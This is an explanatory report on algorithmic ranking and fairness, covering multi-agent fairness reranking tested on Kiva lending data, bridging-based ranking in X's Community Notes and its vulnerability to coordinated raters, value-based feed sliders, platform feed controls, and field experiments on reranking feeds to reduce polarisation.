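Compatibility is higher for lenders who have supported varied loans. If the health and Africa agents both measure recent fairness at 0.5, but a lender's compatibility is 0.8 with the health agent and 0.2 with the Africa agent, the health agent has an 80% chance of being selected and the Africa agent has a 20% chance.

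In one example, the recommender's score counts for 75% and the health agent's for 25%. The health agent gives every health loan a score of 1 and every other loan a score of 0. The table shows four of the six available loans.

| Loan | Recommender's score | Health agent's score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, Central America | 0.3 | 1 | 0.475 |
| Clothing, Middle East | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 |
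| Clothing, Central America | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Health, Africa | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The system addresses the concerns in turn, so no single list has to satisfy them all. The lender sees the top three loans, so a health loan moves into first place, which satisfies the health agent for now. For the next lender, who has similar tastes, the system selects the Africa agent, which raises an African farm loan to third place even though the recommender had scored it zero. By the third visit every concern is satisfied, so the recommender's list goes through unchanged.

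### What the tests on lending data found

The researchers tested the design on past Kiva transactions by 4,005 lenders. They wanted 20% of recommendations to be large loans, which made up only about 4% of the loans, and 30% to be loans from the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates. They measured accuracy by how near the top each list placed loans that the lender had funded, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

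| Method | Accuracy | How much of the worse-served target it met |
|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 0.0074 | 4% |
| Multi-FR, an existing method | 0.0262 | 45% |
| SCRUF-D, all agents at once, Borda rule | 0.0082 | 51% |
| SCRUF-D, lottery, weighted scores | 0.0089 | 99% |

With the lottery and weighted scores, the system met both targets almost fully and was slightly more accurate than with no reranking. But the original recommender was so inaccurate that there was little accuracy to lose, and Multi-FR was about three times as accurate as any version of SCRUF-D. The test also replayed old data, so it can't show whether lenders would fund an unfamiliar loan if they saw it.

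Improving fairness reduced accuracy more in a second test, which used film ratings. The researchers wanted 12% of recommendations to be films with women writers or directors. The original system met 11% of that target, and no version of SCRUF-D met more than 40% of it with an accuracy loss of 5% or less. Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) later combined agents that used different kinds of fairness definition, whereas the earlier tests had used only one kind.

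Simple weighted scoring often did as well as more elaborate voting rules. Two of those rules compare items in pairs, and they failed when the system allocated only one agent. That left two voters, the agent and the recommender, and whichever had more weight won every comparison. Changing the weights had no effect until the other voter had more weight, and then that voter determined the whole ranking. Weighted scoring can reach a compromise between two voters because it combines their scores instead of their rankings.

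The design also burdens some lenders more than others. Lenders with narrow tastes are a poor match for most fairness agents, so they keep recommendations that suit them, while lenders with broad tastes see more of the loans that the system is meant to promote. The researchers call this problem "bossiness" and suggest that a system might require everyone to contribute a little to fairness.

Setting up the agents takes work too. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) left SCRUF-D out of its comparisons because the agents and the voting would have had to be designed and calibrated separately for each of the paper's four datasets.

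Someone must also decide which concerns get an agent. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues held workshops with nine Kiva employees, but no lenders or borrowers, between December 2024 and June 2025. One employee wanted to rotate loans the way a farmers' market rotates vendors between stalls, so that everyone eventually gets a good spot. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders what was fair, and suggested letting each lender decide whether to choose loans or have Kiva choose. Every group agreed on three indicators of fairness, but none could say how to combine them into one assessment. One participant proposed starting with some weights and adjusting them. The researchers now plan a dashboard that shows staff the indicators side by side, which would inform the debate but not resolve it.

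### Ranking by the least convinced group

The rules so far add up support or guarantee a minimum. Bridging-based ranking instead favours items approved by people who usually disagree with each other. Suppose an audience has two groups that usually disagree, one of 60 people and one of 40. Everyone in the larger group approves of item A, and nobody in the smaller group does. In each group, 55% approve of item B. Adding up approvals ranks A first, by 60 to 55, but bridging-based ranking favours B because it has support in both groups.

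| Item | Larger group (60) | Smaller group (40) | Total approvals | Approval in the less convinced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| B | 33 | 22 | 55 | 55% |

A wins by 60 to 55 if the operator counts approvals, but B wins if the operator ranks the options by approval in the less convinced group. The second rule resembles a floor, except that the operator raises the lowest group's approval as far as possible instead of stopping at a fixed level. Choosing B over A gives 22 members of the smaller group something they approve of, but 27 members of the larger group lose an option they approved of and get one they did not.

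### How Community Notes works

The largest test of bridging is Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). At first, a simple majority decided which notes the public saw. The platform replaced this majority rule with bridging on 28 February 2022 and told raters in a banner, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

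The algorithm doesn't know anyone's politics. It works out who tends to disagree with whom from the ratings alone, using this equation:

Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- **μ** is how favourable ratings are in general.
- **iᵤ** is the rater's leniency, since some people mark most notes as helpful.
- **iₙ** is how helpful the note seems once leniency and viewpoint have been taken out.
- **fᵤ** and **fₙ** are the positions of the rater and the note on a single line. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers it.

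The software adjusts all these numbers to fit its predictions to the real ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) rebuilt the basic model with penalties matching X's, which are five times as large on the i terms as on the f terms. The model therefore attributes a note's popularity to shared viewpoint where it can, and gives the note a high iₙ only if raters on both sides liked it.

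Under the basic test, X shows a note if iₙ is above 0.4 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5 (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, 2025). In the invented example below, μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and the two camps are at +1 and −1.

| Note | iₙ | fₙ | Predicted rating from the +1 camp | Predicted rating from the −1 camp | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
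| Partisan | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | No |
| Bridging | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |

If 90 of 100 raters belonged to the first camp, the partisan note would have the higher average rating, 0.9 against 0.78, but X would still withhold it.

Recommender systems have long used the same equation to personalize recommendations. A film service, for example, uses the product fᵤ × fₙ to find items close to each user's own position. Community Notes has the opposite purpose, so it sets this product aside and looks for notes that appeal to users with different positions.

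X publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can rerun the process, which they can't do with its main feed. *Request a Note* (2025) reports a reconstruction that gave 99.7% of notes the same status as X did. The system in use adds other models and filters to the basic equation.

### Few notes, and late

Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes, from data released in June 2026, and found that only 10.85% of notes worldwide were published. Some of the rest were poor and should not have been published, but others attracted too few raters. In Greek, only 7.76% of notes were published. Adjusting for the number of ratings each note received raised the Greek rate to 11.68%, so the problem there seems to be a shortage of raters rather than the rule itself. Hindi was the only language that stayed below the worldwide rate after the adjustment.

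Notes are also slow. The research organisation ISD found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note (*Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board*, 2025). Notes reduce engagement with the posts they correct, but ISD says most views come in the first few hours after posting. Because a bridging rule needs ratings from both sides, it will probably always be slower than a rule that needs ratings from only one.

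The evidence on accuracy is less direct. Agreement between opponents doesn't prove that a note is true, since both sides can share a mistake. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in which a small, politically balanced crowd matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news. They also cite a study in which raters' odds of judging a note helpful were 2.33 times as high if it linked to an outside source. Both findings suggest that raters respond to evidence, but neither shows how many published notes are correct. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings and found that the algorithm withheld a substantial share of the helpful notes.

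### Bland items and the status quo

Critics worry that bridging rewards content that offends nobody. Suppose there are two groups of 50 people. All of one group and half of the other approve of a hard-hitting investigation, while 60% of each group approve of a mild feature article. Bridging picks the article because its lowest approval in either group is 60%, compared with 50% for the investigation. Yet across both groups, 75 people approve of the investigation and only 60 approve of the article.

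How much bridging favors bland items depends on what raters are asked. On X, raters from both sides must find a note helpful, so a vague note that merely annoys nobody should fail. Likes are a worse basis for bridging because people can like a kitten video whatever their politics. An operator could reduce this effect by applying bridging only among items on the same subject, or by adding a bridging score to a weighted sum. The second option brings back the problem of choosing a weight.

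The charge of favouring the status quo is harder to answer. When raters can't agree on a note, the post stays up without one, which benefits its author. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study of 13 countries in which the system consistently did too little about polarising content around recent elections. Defenders can reply that people trust the notes because of this restraint. ISD thinks there may be a trade-off, in which publishing notes on more controversial posts would erode trust in all of them. But withholding a note can also make a false post more believable. In an experiment that Andreou and Sirivianos describe, attaching warnings to some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings look more accurate.

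### Minorities, and who counts as a group

Bridging gives a minority a veto that it wouldn't have in a simple count. In the example with items A and B, the 40 could block something that all of the 60 wanted. The majority gets the same veto, though. If a note corrects a rumour about a small religious community, and most raters outside that community either believe the rumour or don't care, the note will fail however well the community's members document it. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite an argument by Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026) that moderation by consensus pressures minority raters to vote with the majority. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by proven reliability instead of agreement, but someone would then have to judge which ratings had been right. Claims that rest on a right, such as protection from discrimination, are probably safer as constraints that no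 vote can override.

Only groups that the system recognises have a veto. Suppose the audience of 100 also divides into 50 younger and 50 older people, and that 60% of each group approve of item A and 55% approve of item B. If the system groups people by age, A becomes the bridging choice, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Community Notes learns the main division among raters from their ratings, so staff don't have to assign people to groups. Its designers still chose to model only one division. According to X's documentation, using a single dimension helps to avoid overfitting (mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones), and X expects to add dimensions as the data grow.

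When Andreou and Sirivianos allowed a second line, they found another division largely independent of left and right. They interpret it as a difference in trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but 11.7% of those that caused the most.

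People on the left and right may both find a note helpful, but only if they trust health agencies. Such a note bridges the political divide but not the divide over trust in those agencies. Andreou and Sirivianos argue that the model should at least record this second disagreement, and they treat what to do about it as a design choice. They don't claim that X should publish such notes, some of which may be worse. If X required agreement across both divides, it could well publish even fewer notes.

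### When raters coordinate

Anyone who knows how Community Notes ratings work can try to organise them. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a post about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine by a conspiracy account called Shadow of Ezra. A note refuting the post earned "helpful" status within about three hours. The account then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The timing suggests that the campaign had an effect, but notes can also lose their status as ordinary ratings come in. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another urged subscribers to rate notes.

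Bridging offers some protection against this. If a crowd of like-minded people vote a note down together, the model can attribute much of their dislike to viewpoint, so the note's iₙ falls less than a simple average would. The protection is weaker against a group that prepares. Its members could first rate other notes as their opponents would, so that the model placed them in the opposing camp. Their later votes would then look like agreement across the divide. The simulations with X's algorithm found that small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared. A small minority of raters already cast most of the ratings.

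*Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists several defences X has added against manipulation, including software that detects cliques of people who rate together and a model that predicts whether a note's status will flip. X also has a stabilisation period, in which it collects more ratings on notes that have provisionally passed. Waiting for more ratings makes notes harder to manipulate, but gives the misleading post more time to spread without a note.

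## Can users state their own values and get a feed that follows them?

Community Notes needs a single verdict on each note because X shows the same notes to everyone. Feeds are already personal, so two people who disagree about how much ambition or tradition should count could each set their own weights. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Farnaz Jahanbakhsh, Dora Zhao and colleagues built a system that lets users do this and tested it on people's own X feeds.

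### Nineteen sliders

The researchers needed a set of values that would cover most posts and still fit on a screen. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which has been tested in many populations. Its current version has 19 values in four groups.

| Group | Values, as users saw them |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | independent thoughts; independent actions; novelty; pleasure |
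| Self-enhancement | achievement; power; wealth; reputation |
| Conservation | personal security; societal security; tradition; lawfulness; respect; humility |
| Self-transcendence | caring; responsibility; equality; connection to nature; tolerance |

"Conservation" here means keeping life stable, not protecting nature. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, have similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

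To find these values in posts, the researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the 19 definitions, two examples they had labelled by hand, and each post's text, images and links. The model scored each post from 0 to 6 on every value. On 4,562 posts that at least four people had also labelled, its scores differed from the average human score by an average of 0.95 points. A single person's scores differed from the average of the other people's by 1.07 points. The model was therefore about as reliable as one human rater, though an error of nearly a point is large on this scale.

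A post can score 0 for a value either because it is unrelated to that value or because it contradicts it. A post mocking tradition and a photograph of a sandwich would both score 0 for tradition, so turning up the tradition slider can't move the mocking post below the photograph.

Users set a weight for each value with a slider that runs from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more) in steps of 0.25. If w is a user's weight for a value and v is the post's score for it, then:

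Score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

In this invented example, the user has moved four sliders and left the rest at 0.

| Post | Caring (weight 1) | Equality (0.5) | Tolerance (0.5) | Power (−1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: thanks to a nurse who stayed late | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B: appeal for a refugee charity | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7.5 |
| C: politician boasting of a victory | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | −4.5 |

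Post B ranks first, even though caring has the highest weight and post A expresses it more strongly. Because the formula adds the scores, a post that touches on several of a user's chosen values can rank above one that fully expresses the most important value. Users also can't set conditions with the sliders, such as giving caring more weight only in political posts.

The formula uses predicted engagement only to break ties, but all the posts came from X's For You feed, so X had already selected them partly for engagement.

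### Could people tell which feed was theirs?

The first experiment, in March 2025, involved 141 X users in the United States. They answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values, and a browser extension collected posts from their feeds. In each of four rounds, the software made two 20-post feeds from about 270 posts, one in X's order and the other ranked by a single value the participant had rated highly. The feeds appeared side by side without labels, and participants chose the one they thought had more content reflecting that value.

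They chose correctly in 76.1% of rounds, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 89.7% for caring and 89.1% for equality, but 62.0% for independent actions and 47.1% for respect. Some values may be hard to grasp from a short definition. X's ranking may also already favour values such as novelty and independence, leaving less contrast between the feeds.

In July 2025, 250 other people used the sliders themselves. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues assigned them to groups that could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. Participants watched their feed change as they moved the sliders, then tried to tell it from X's feed in four rounds with new posts. People who had moved one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more than one. Moving more sliders after that made little difference. In the main analysis, the researchers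 tested for a steady decline and found no significant one. The drop after one slider came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming.

These percentages include lucky guesses, so they overstate how often people recognised their feed. If people who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed at random, a success rate of 72.6% corresponds to recognition in about 45% of rounds, and a rate of 61.5% to recognition in only 23%. People who want several values at once, as most probably do, would therefore often be unable to tell that their settings had worked.

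The experiments measured whether people could recognise their settings in a feed, not whether they liked the result. Each person used the system in a single session, so the study can't show whether anyone would keep reading such a feed.

### How far the new feeds departed from X's

The researchers also compared the order of posts in the two kinds of feed, using 188 value-ranked feeds from the 47 people who could move every slider. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is based on pairs of posts:

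τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.06, which means the two feeds put about 53 of every 100 pairs in the same order, leaving ties aside. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, so a few people's feeds were fairly close to X's order.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. Their measurements of content support this better than a tau near 0, which shuffling the posts at random would also produce. They added up the model's scores for each value across a feed, counting posts near the top more heavily. The maximum possible total was 42.4. In X's feeds, values focused on the self averaged 4.14 and values focused on other people averaged 1.55. The users' settings raised self-transcendence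 values by 4.47 but self-enhancement values by only 1.27.

People's slider settings matched their questionnaire answers only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. What people want to read about apparently differs somewhat from what they value. For example, someone who cares about being wealthy may not want to see posts about other people's wealth.

### What the platforms offer

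Most of the controls large platforms introduced in 2025 and 2026 deal with topics. Instagram launched Your Algorithm in December 2025 for Reels, its short videos, and later extended it to Explore and the main feed, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). The tool shows users the topics Instagram has inferred from their activity and lets them add or remove topics.

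Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that language models had made this possible, in an essay reprinted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. Ranking systems compare posts using lists of numbers that users can't read, but language models can now describe a cluster of similar posts in ordinary words, such as "men's fashion".

Leech reports in *How to train your algorithm* that users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, had been jokingly addressing posts to the algorithm. Meta then made this a feature. A user writes a public post beginning "Dear Algo", followed by what they want to see more or less of, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Other users can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Because requests are public, asking for fewer posts about pregnancy or debt may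 reveal something private.

Facebook introduced its own version of Your Algorithm in October 2026. Users can edit their topics or describe what they want in their own words, and Meta says recommendations change within the same session. *Tired of AI slop?* (Kumari, 2026) gives the example of asking for more smartphone reviews but fewer promotional videos. Also in October, YouTube began letting some users in the United States create a separate feed from a description such as "10-minute workout videos", according to Jagran's Hindi-language report *अपनी भाषा में लिखकर तैयार करें मनपसंद फीड*.

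Bluesky, a smaller network that began as a Twitter project, lets users choose among feeds that other people have built. The table compares these controls.

| Control | What the user changes | What the operator or feed provider still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Your Algorithm (Instagram, Facebook) | A list of topics and, on Facebook, requests in free text | Which posts match, how much a request counts and how everything else ranks |
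| Dear Algo (Threads) | A public request that lasts three days | Which posts match, how much the request counts and how everything else ranks |
| Custom feeds (YouTube) | The description of a separate feed | Which videos match, their order and the whole of the main feed |
| Choice of feeds (Bluesky) | Which feed to read | The rules of that feed, unless the user builds it |

Operators also decide which requests to accept. Engadget's *Don't like your Facebook feed?* reports that Instagram's tool wouldn't let its reporter add "posts from people I follow" or ask for fewer advertisements. When Mosseri previewed easier ways to reach the controls in June 2026, the most popular comments asked for a feed of posts from people users follow. Meta earns its money from advertisements, and recommended posts from strangers keep people in its apps, so the refused requests are probably among the most costly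 to grant.

### Topics are not values

A topic is what a post is about, whereas a value is what the post supports. Someone who adds "immigration" to their topics may get both posts that welcome refugees and posts that insult refugees. The platform's usual predictions still influence which come first, so the feed can favour whichever posts provoke the most replies. A slider for tolerance would rank the welcoming posts higher, along with posts that support tolerance at school or within a family.

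Free text could narrow this difference by letting a user ask for calmer posts about politics, for example. The operator would need a model that recognises calm posts and would have to give the request enough weight for those posts to outrank livelier ones. Mosseri said in June 2026 that Instagram was still working on requests for moods and types of content. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also see promise in natural language, because it can express conditions and combinations that their sliders couldn't.

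### Do people use the controls, and do they work?

Outsiders know little about either question. Annenberg School for Communication's *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* describes a study by Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, who compared controls on the five platforms most popular with American teenagers. He identified nine common types and found that they varied widely between platforms, and that there was little understanding of how they altered feeds. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet policy, titled the qualitative part of its report on YouTube's controls "Nothing changed". Accounts like these can record frustration but can't measure how often the controls work.

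Meta's announcements of its new tools don't include figures for how many people use the existing ones. A columnist for Social Media Today predicts that most people will never bother and calls Your Algorithm more "the illusion of control" than the real thing. The columnist has no usage data either, and bases the prediction on people's neglect of privacy and security settings. Researchers writing in The Hill asked platforms that present user controls as a remedy for harm to publish data they already have on how many people change the settings and how much time they spend in algorithmic feeds.

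Some indirect evidence suggests that direct requests are scarce. When Facebook added "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, its engineers had to train a model on fewer data points than usual, whereas likes and other interactions provided billions of examples, according to Meta (2022).

If few people use a control, it has little effect on what the public as a whole sees. Suppose 5% of users, who see an average amount of ragebait, turn on a setting that halves it. Total exposure to ragebait then falls by 2.5%. A control may still matter a great deal to some of the people who use it, such as someone recovering from an eating disorder who wants no more dieting videos.

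For everyone else, the default determines the feed. Mosseri has said that when Instagram makes the chronological feed the default, "people use the app a lot less". *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) cites other tests. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for a long time saw about 38% fewer posts and other items a day. When Meta tried partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

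These results give companies a reason to offer user-controlled feeds as an option but not as the default. Staff may have the same incentive, since the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, found that companies often tie employees' performance measures to engagement. Australia has passed a law that will let users opt out of algorithmic feeds, but the media lecturer Lisa Harrison said in The Standard's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) that it was uncertain whether anyone would do so.

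### When a request conflicts with behaviour

Facebook combines what users write with what Meta calls "everything we already understand about what you enjoy", which comes largely from their behaviour. If someone asks for fewer celebrity videos but keeps watching them to the end, their stated and revealed preferences conflict, and Meta decides how much each counts. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a topic the user adds gets extra weight for a limited period. After that, the user's behaviour presumably regains much of its influence.

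Letting requests expire can be reasonable, because somebody who wants basketball posts during a final may not want them the following week. But Threads' three-day limit doesn't suit a lasting value, because a user who always wanted more tolerant posts would have to renew the request more than 120 times a year.

A platform that overrides a user's request can argue that the user's behaviour shows what they really want. Overriding a request is harder to defend than ignoring a survey answer, because a person who asks for fewer celebrity videos may want help with a habit they already know about. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a model bill, drafted by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, that would require platforms to take "all reasonable steps" to make their output consistent with users' stated preferences. Regulators would still have to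 decide what counts as consistent, such as how many celebrity videos a week a platform could show someone who asked for fewer.

### Feeds from independent providers

An operator that profits from engagement has a reason to keep user controls weak. Users could avoid this conflict of interest by getting their ranking from someone else. Bluesky runs on an open protocol, a public set of technical rules, so anyone can build a feed or a new application for it. Berjon (2025) argues that this gives people many different views of the world. Users can also choose who moderates their content, and can move their data and followers to another provider.

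Another argument for choice, from Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, is that a central rule can't suit everyone. Some people want to avoid misinformation entirely, while others want to see what their relatives are reading so they can discuss it with them. When members of minorities quote racist abuse to report it, platforms sometimes treat their posts as hate speech.

Bluesky users can build their own feeds with tools such as Skyfeed and Graze, but they have to translate what they want into keywords, filters and lists of accounts. El Malki and colleagues designed Bonsai to make this easier. The user describes the purpose of a feed in plain language, and a language model suggests sources and criteria. Bonsai then fetches posts from those sources, and a language model scores them against the criteria. The user chooses how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the final order, and can edit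 every stage.

In Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?*, 15 Bluesky users tried Bonsai for an average of 12 days. They found new material and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. Some enjoyed the work and others found it a strain. Their comments suggested that a mixture of self-built and engagement-based feeds might suit people best. The general public would probably have less patience than these participants, who already used a network known for custom feeds.

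Most people could choose a ready-made feed instead of configuring their own. A local library could offer one for civic news, for example. But its readers would be accepting the library's values in place of the platform's, and might know no more about how it ranked posts. An independent provider that sells advertising has the same reason to pursue engagement as Meta does. A provider that uses a language model to read posts must also pay for it. El Malki and colleagues name cost, delay and safety as reasons why large platforms have been slow to put such models into their feeds.

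Users who are free to leave put pressure on a provider only if they notice that something is wrong. They may not notice, because a person can be attached to a feed that wastes their evenings.

### What one person's settings can't settle

Many of a feed's effects fall on people other than its user. If a user asks for posts that spread rumours about a neighbouring community, a system that followed the request would please the user but could endanger the neighbours, who have no say in what the feed shows. Moderation rules can remove the worst posts whatever a user asks for, but someone other than the user has to write those rules.

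Users' settings can also make it harder for new creators to find an audience. In the music example from the previous section, the service guaranteed new artists 10% of plays. If nine in ten listeners blocked new artists, and everyone listened for the same amount of time, the remaining tenth would have to hear only new artists for the service to keep its guarantee. The combined settings would nearly shut new artists out of the service, even though no individual listener had decided to do that. Mosseri defends recommendations by saying they let a creator with no audience find one overnight. That would be much harder in a feed restricted to accounts people already follow.

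Personal settings may also reduce what people have in common. Mosseri thinks letting people shape their feeds is "unambiguously good", but he worries that AI will eventually generate entire apps for each person and undermine shared experiences. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues are concerned about ordinary feeds too, because users could mute every value that competes with their own. They suggest limiting how far a user can shift a value's prevalence from the population norm, or using bridging to find posts that express other values but still have broad appeal.

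Under such a limit, a user who set tradition to −1 would still see some posts that support it. Whoever chose the limit would decide how much everyone has to see of other people's values. A platform or government could also use the technique to impose its own values, a risk that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge. Once a model has scored every post for tradition or lawfulness, an operator could promote either one to millions of people by changing a single weight.

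## What happens when real feeds are ranked by other values?

People used the value sliders for only one session, but other researchers have altered real feeds for days, weeks or months. Most were studying affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

The longest of these experiments, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), compared five rankings at once. From September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election, the researchers changed what 9,386 people in the United States saw on Facebook, X and Reddit.

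### Five ways to score a post

Participants installed a browser extension on their desktop or laptop. When they opened a feed, the extension sent about the first 50 posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared. The control group's posts went through the same server and came back unchanged. The server took half a second for everyone, so slower loading couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

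Academic judges chose three of the rankings in a competition. The organisers added two of their own, both built on Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw helped fund the tests of those two rankings.

The organisers' simpler ranking, Uprank Bridging, averaged six classifier scores for each post or comment: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. Their other ranking, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, started from the same average and subtracted two penalties:

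Score = constructive average − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

The persuasion penalty is the average of fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The toxicity penalty is the average of general toxicity, insults, threats and identity attacks. Suppose a furious but well-argued post about a hospital closure has a constructive average of 0.5, a persuasion score of 0.5 and a toxicity score of 0.3, while a mild anecdote about the same hospital has a constructive average of 0.3 and no penalties. Uprank Bridging ranks the furious post first, by 0.5 to 0.3. With the penalties, the furious post's score drops to 0.1 and it ranks below the anecdote.

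The organisers had to discard some classifiers. One for nuance mostly measured comment length, and one for profanity flagged too many constructive comments.

The rankings from the competition brought in posts that the platform hadn't selected. Diverse Approval replaced every post about politics or social issues with one that both parties would probably like. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each possible replacement. A post needed at least 3 for both, and the lower score determined how likely the system was to use it. This is bridging based on a model's estimates instead of people's votes, and the team did not systematically check the estimates.

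Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of each feed. It used GPT-4o to find posts that contradicted political stereotypes, such as one reporting that Texas produced more solar energy than California. It also favoured posts in which a source the reader usually agreed with took a position the reader didn't share, or a source the reader usually disagreed with took one the reader did share. It filtered out outrage bait, gloomy posts and strongly partisan ones.

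Add News inserted stories into a person's feed without removing anything. The stories came from 95 news outlets that two rating services considered reliable, and were limited to 15% of the person's daily posts. The selection gave half its weight to moderate outlets and a quarter each to left-leaning and right-leaning ones. The software then chose stories similar to posts the person had recently been shown.

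### Small effects, and how sure they are

Stray and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, including a plan to pool all five rankings and compare them with the control group. To measure polarisation, they asked participants how warmly they felt towards each party's voters, from 0 to 100 degrees, and how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The table shows the changes relative to the control group. An asterisk marks a result that would occur by chance less than one time in 20 if the ranking had no effect.

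| Ranking | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Reported experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
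| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

As part of the pooled fall in polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, which averaged about 40 degrees, narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues point out that the American gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the change would undo two and a half years of growth, though more than 96% of the gap would remain. The gap narrowed partly because people felt slightly cooler towards their own party, as well as slightly warmer towards the other.

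Only two of the five rankings, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", individually produced a statistically significant reduction in polarisation. The experiment was too small to establish whether these two work better than the other three. The estimated effect was a reduction for all five, which is some reason to think a range of designs could work.

The result is not statistically strong. On its own, the 1.5-degree change narrowly misses the one-in-20 significance threshold. The full index meets it, but the team tested eight survey outcomes, and the index would probably no longer be significant after a strict correction for that many tests. The decline in reported experience would remain significant. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the rankings began, the fall in polarisation was about half as large and not significant. But when the researchers excluded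 only those who used X for more than five minutes a week, the effect was the same as in the full sample, so it doesn't seem to depend on heavy use of X.

The surveys measured experience by asking whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they thought was bad for the world. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, an account of the project for a general audience, suggests that the rankings had too little testing with users, or that news about the other side is unpleasant to read. It also suggests that the new posts displaced ones people valued, which fits Challenging Stereotypes but not Add News, which left the old posts in the feed.

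Trust in other people rose slightly, but the researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. Even Add News didn't raise news knowledge. That measure was imprecise, since each survey asked people to judge only five headlines true or false.

The recruiters screened more than 250,000 people. Of these, 17,095 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 of that last group answered the final survey in January 2025, when the new rankings had been running for three to four months. People dropped out at about the same rate in every group, so dropout probably didn't create the difference between the groups. But those who stayed had kept a research extension in their browser for months for about $10, and nobody knows whether less patient people would have responded the same way.

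### Demoting hostility, or switching the algorithm off

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) targeted hostile posts more directly. They used a language model to check each political post in people's X feeds for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. They classed posts expressing at least four as polarising, and these made up about a tenth of the average feed.

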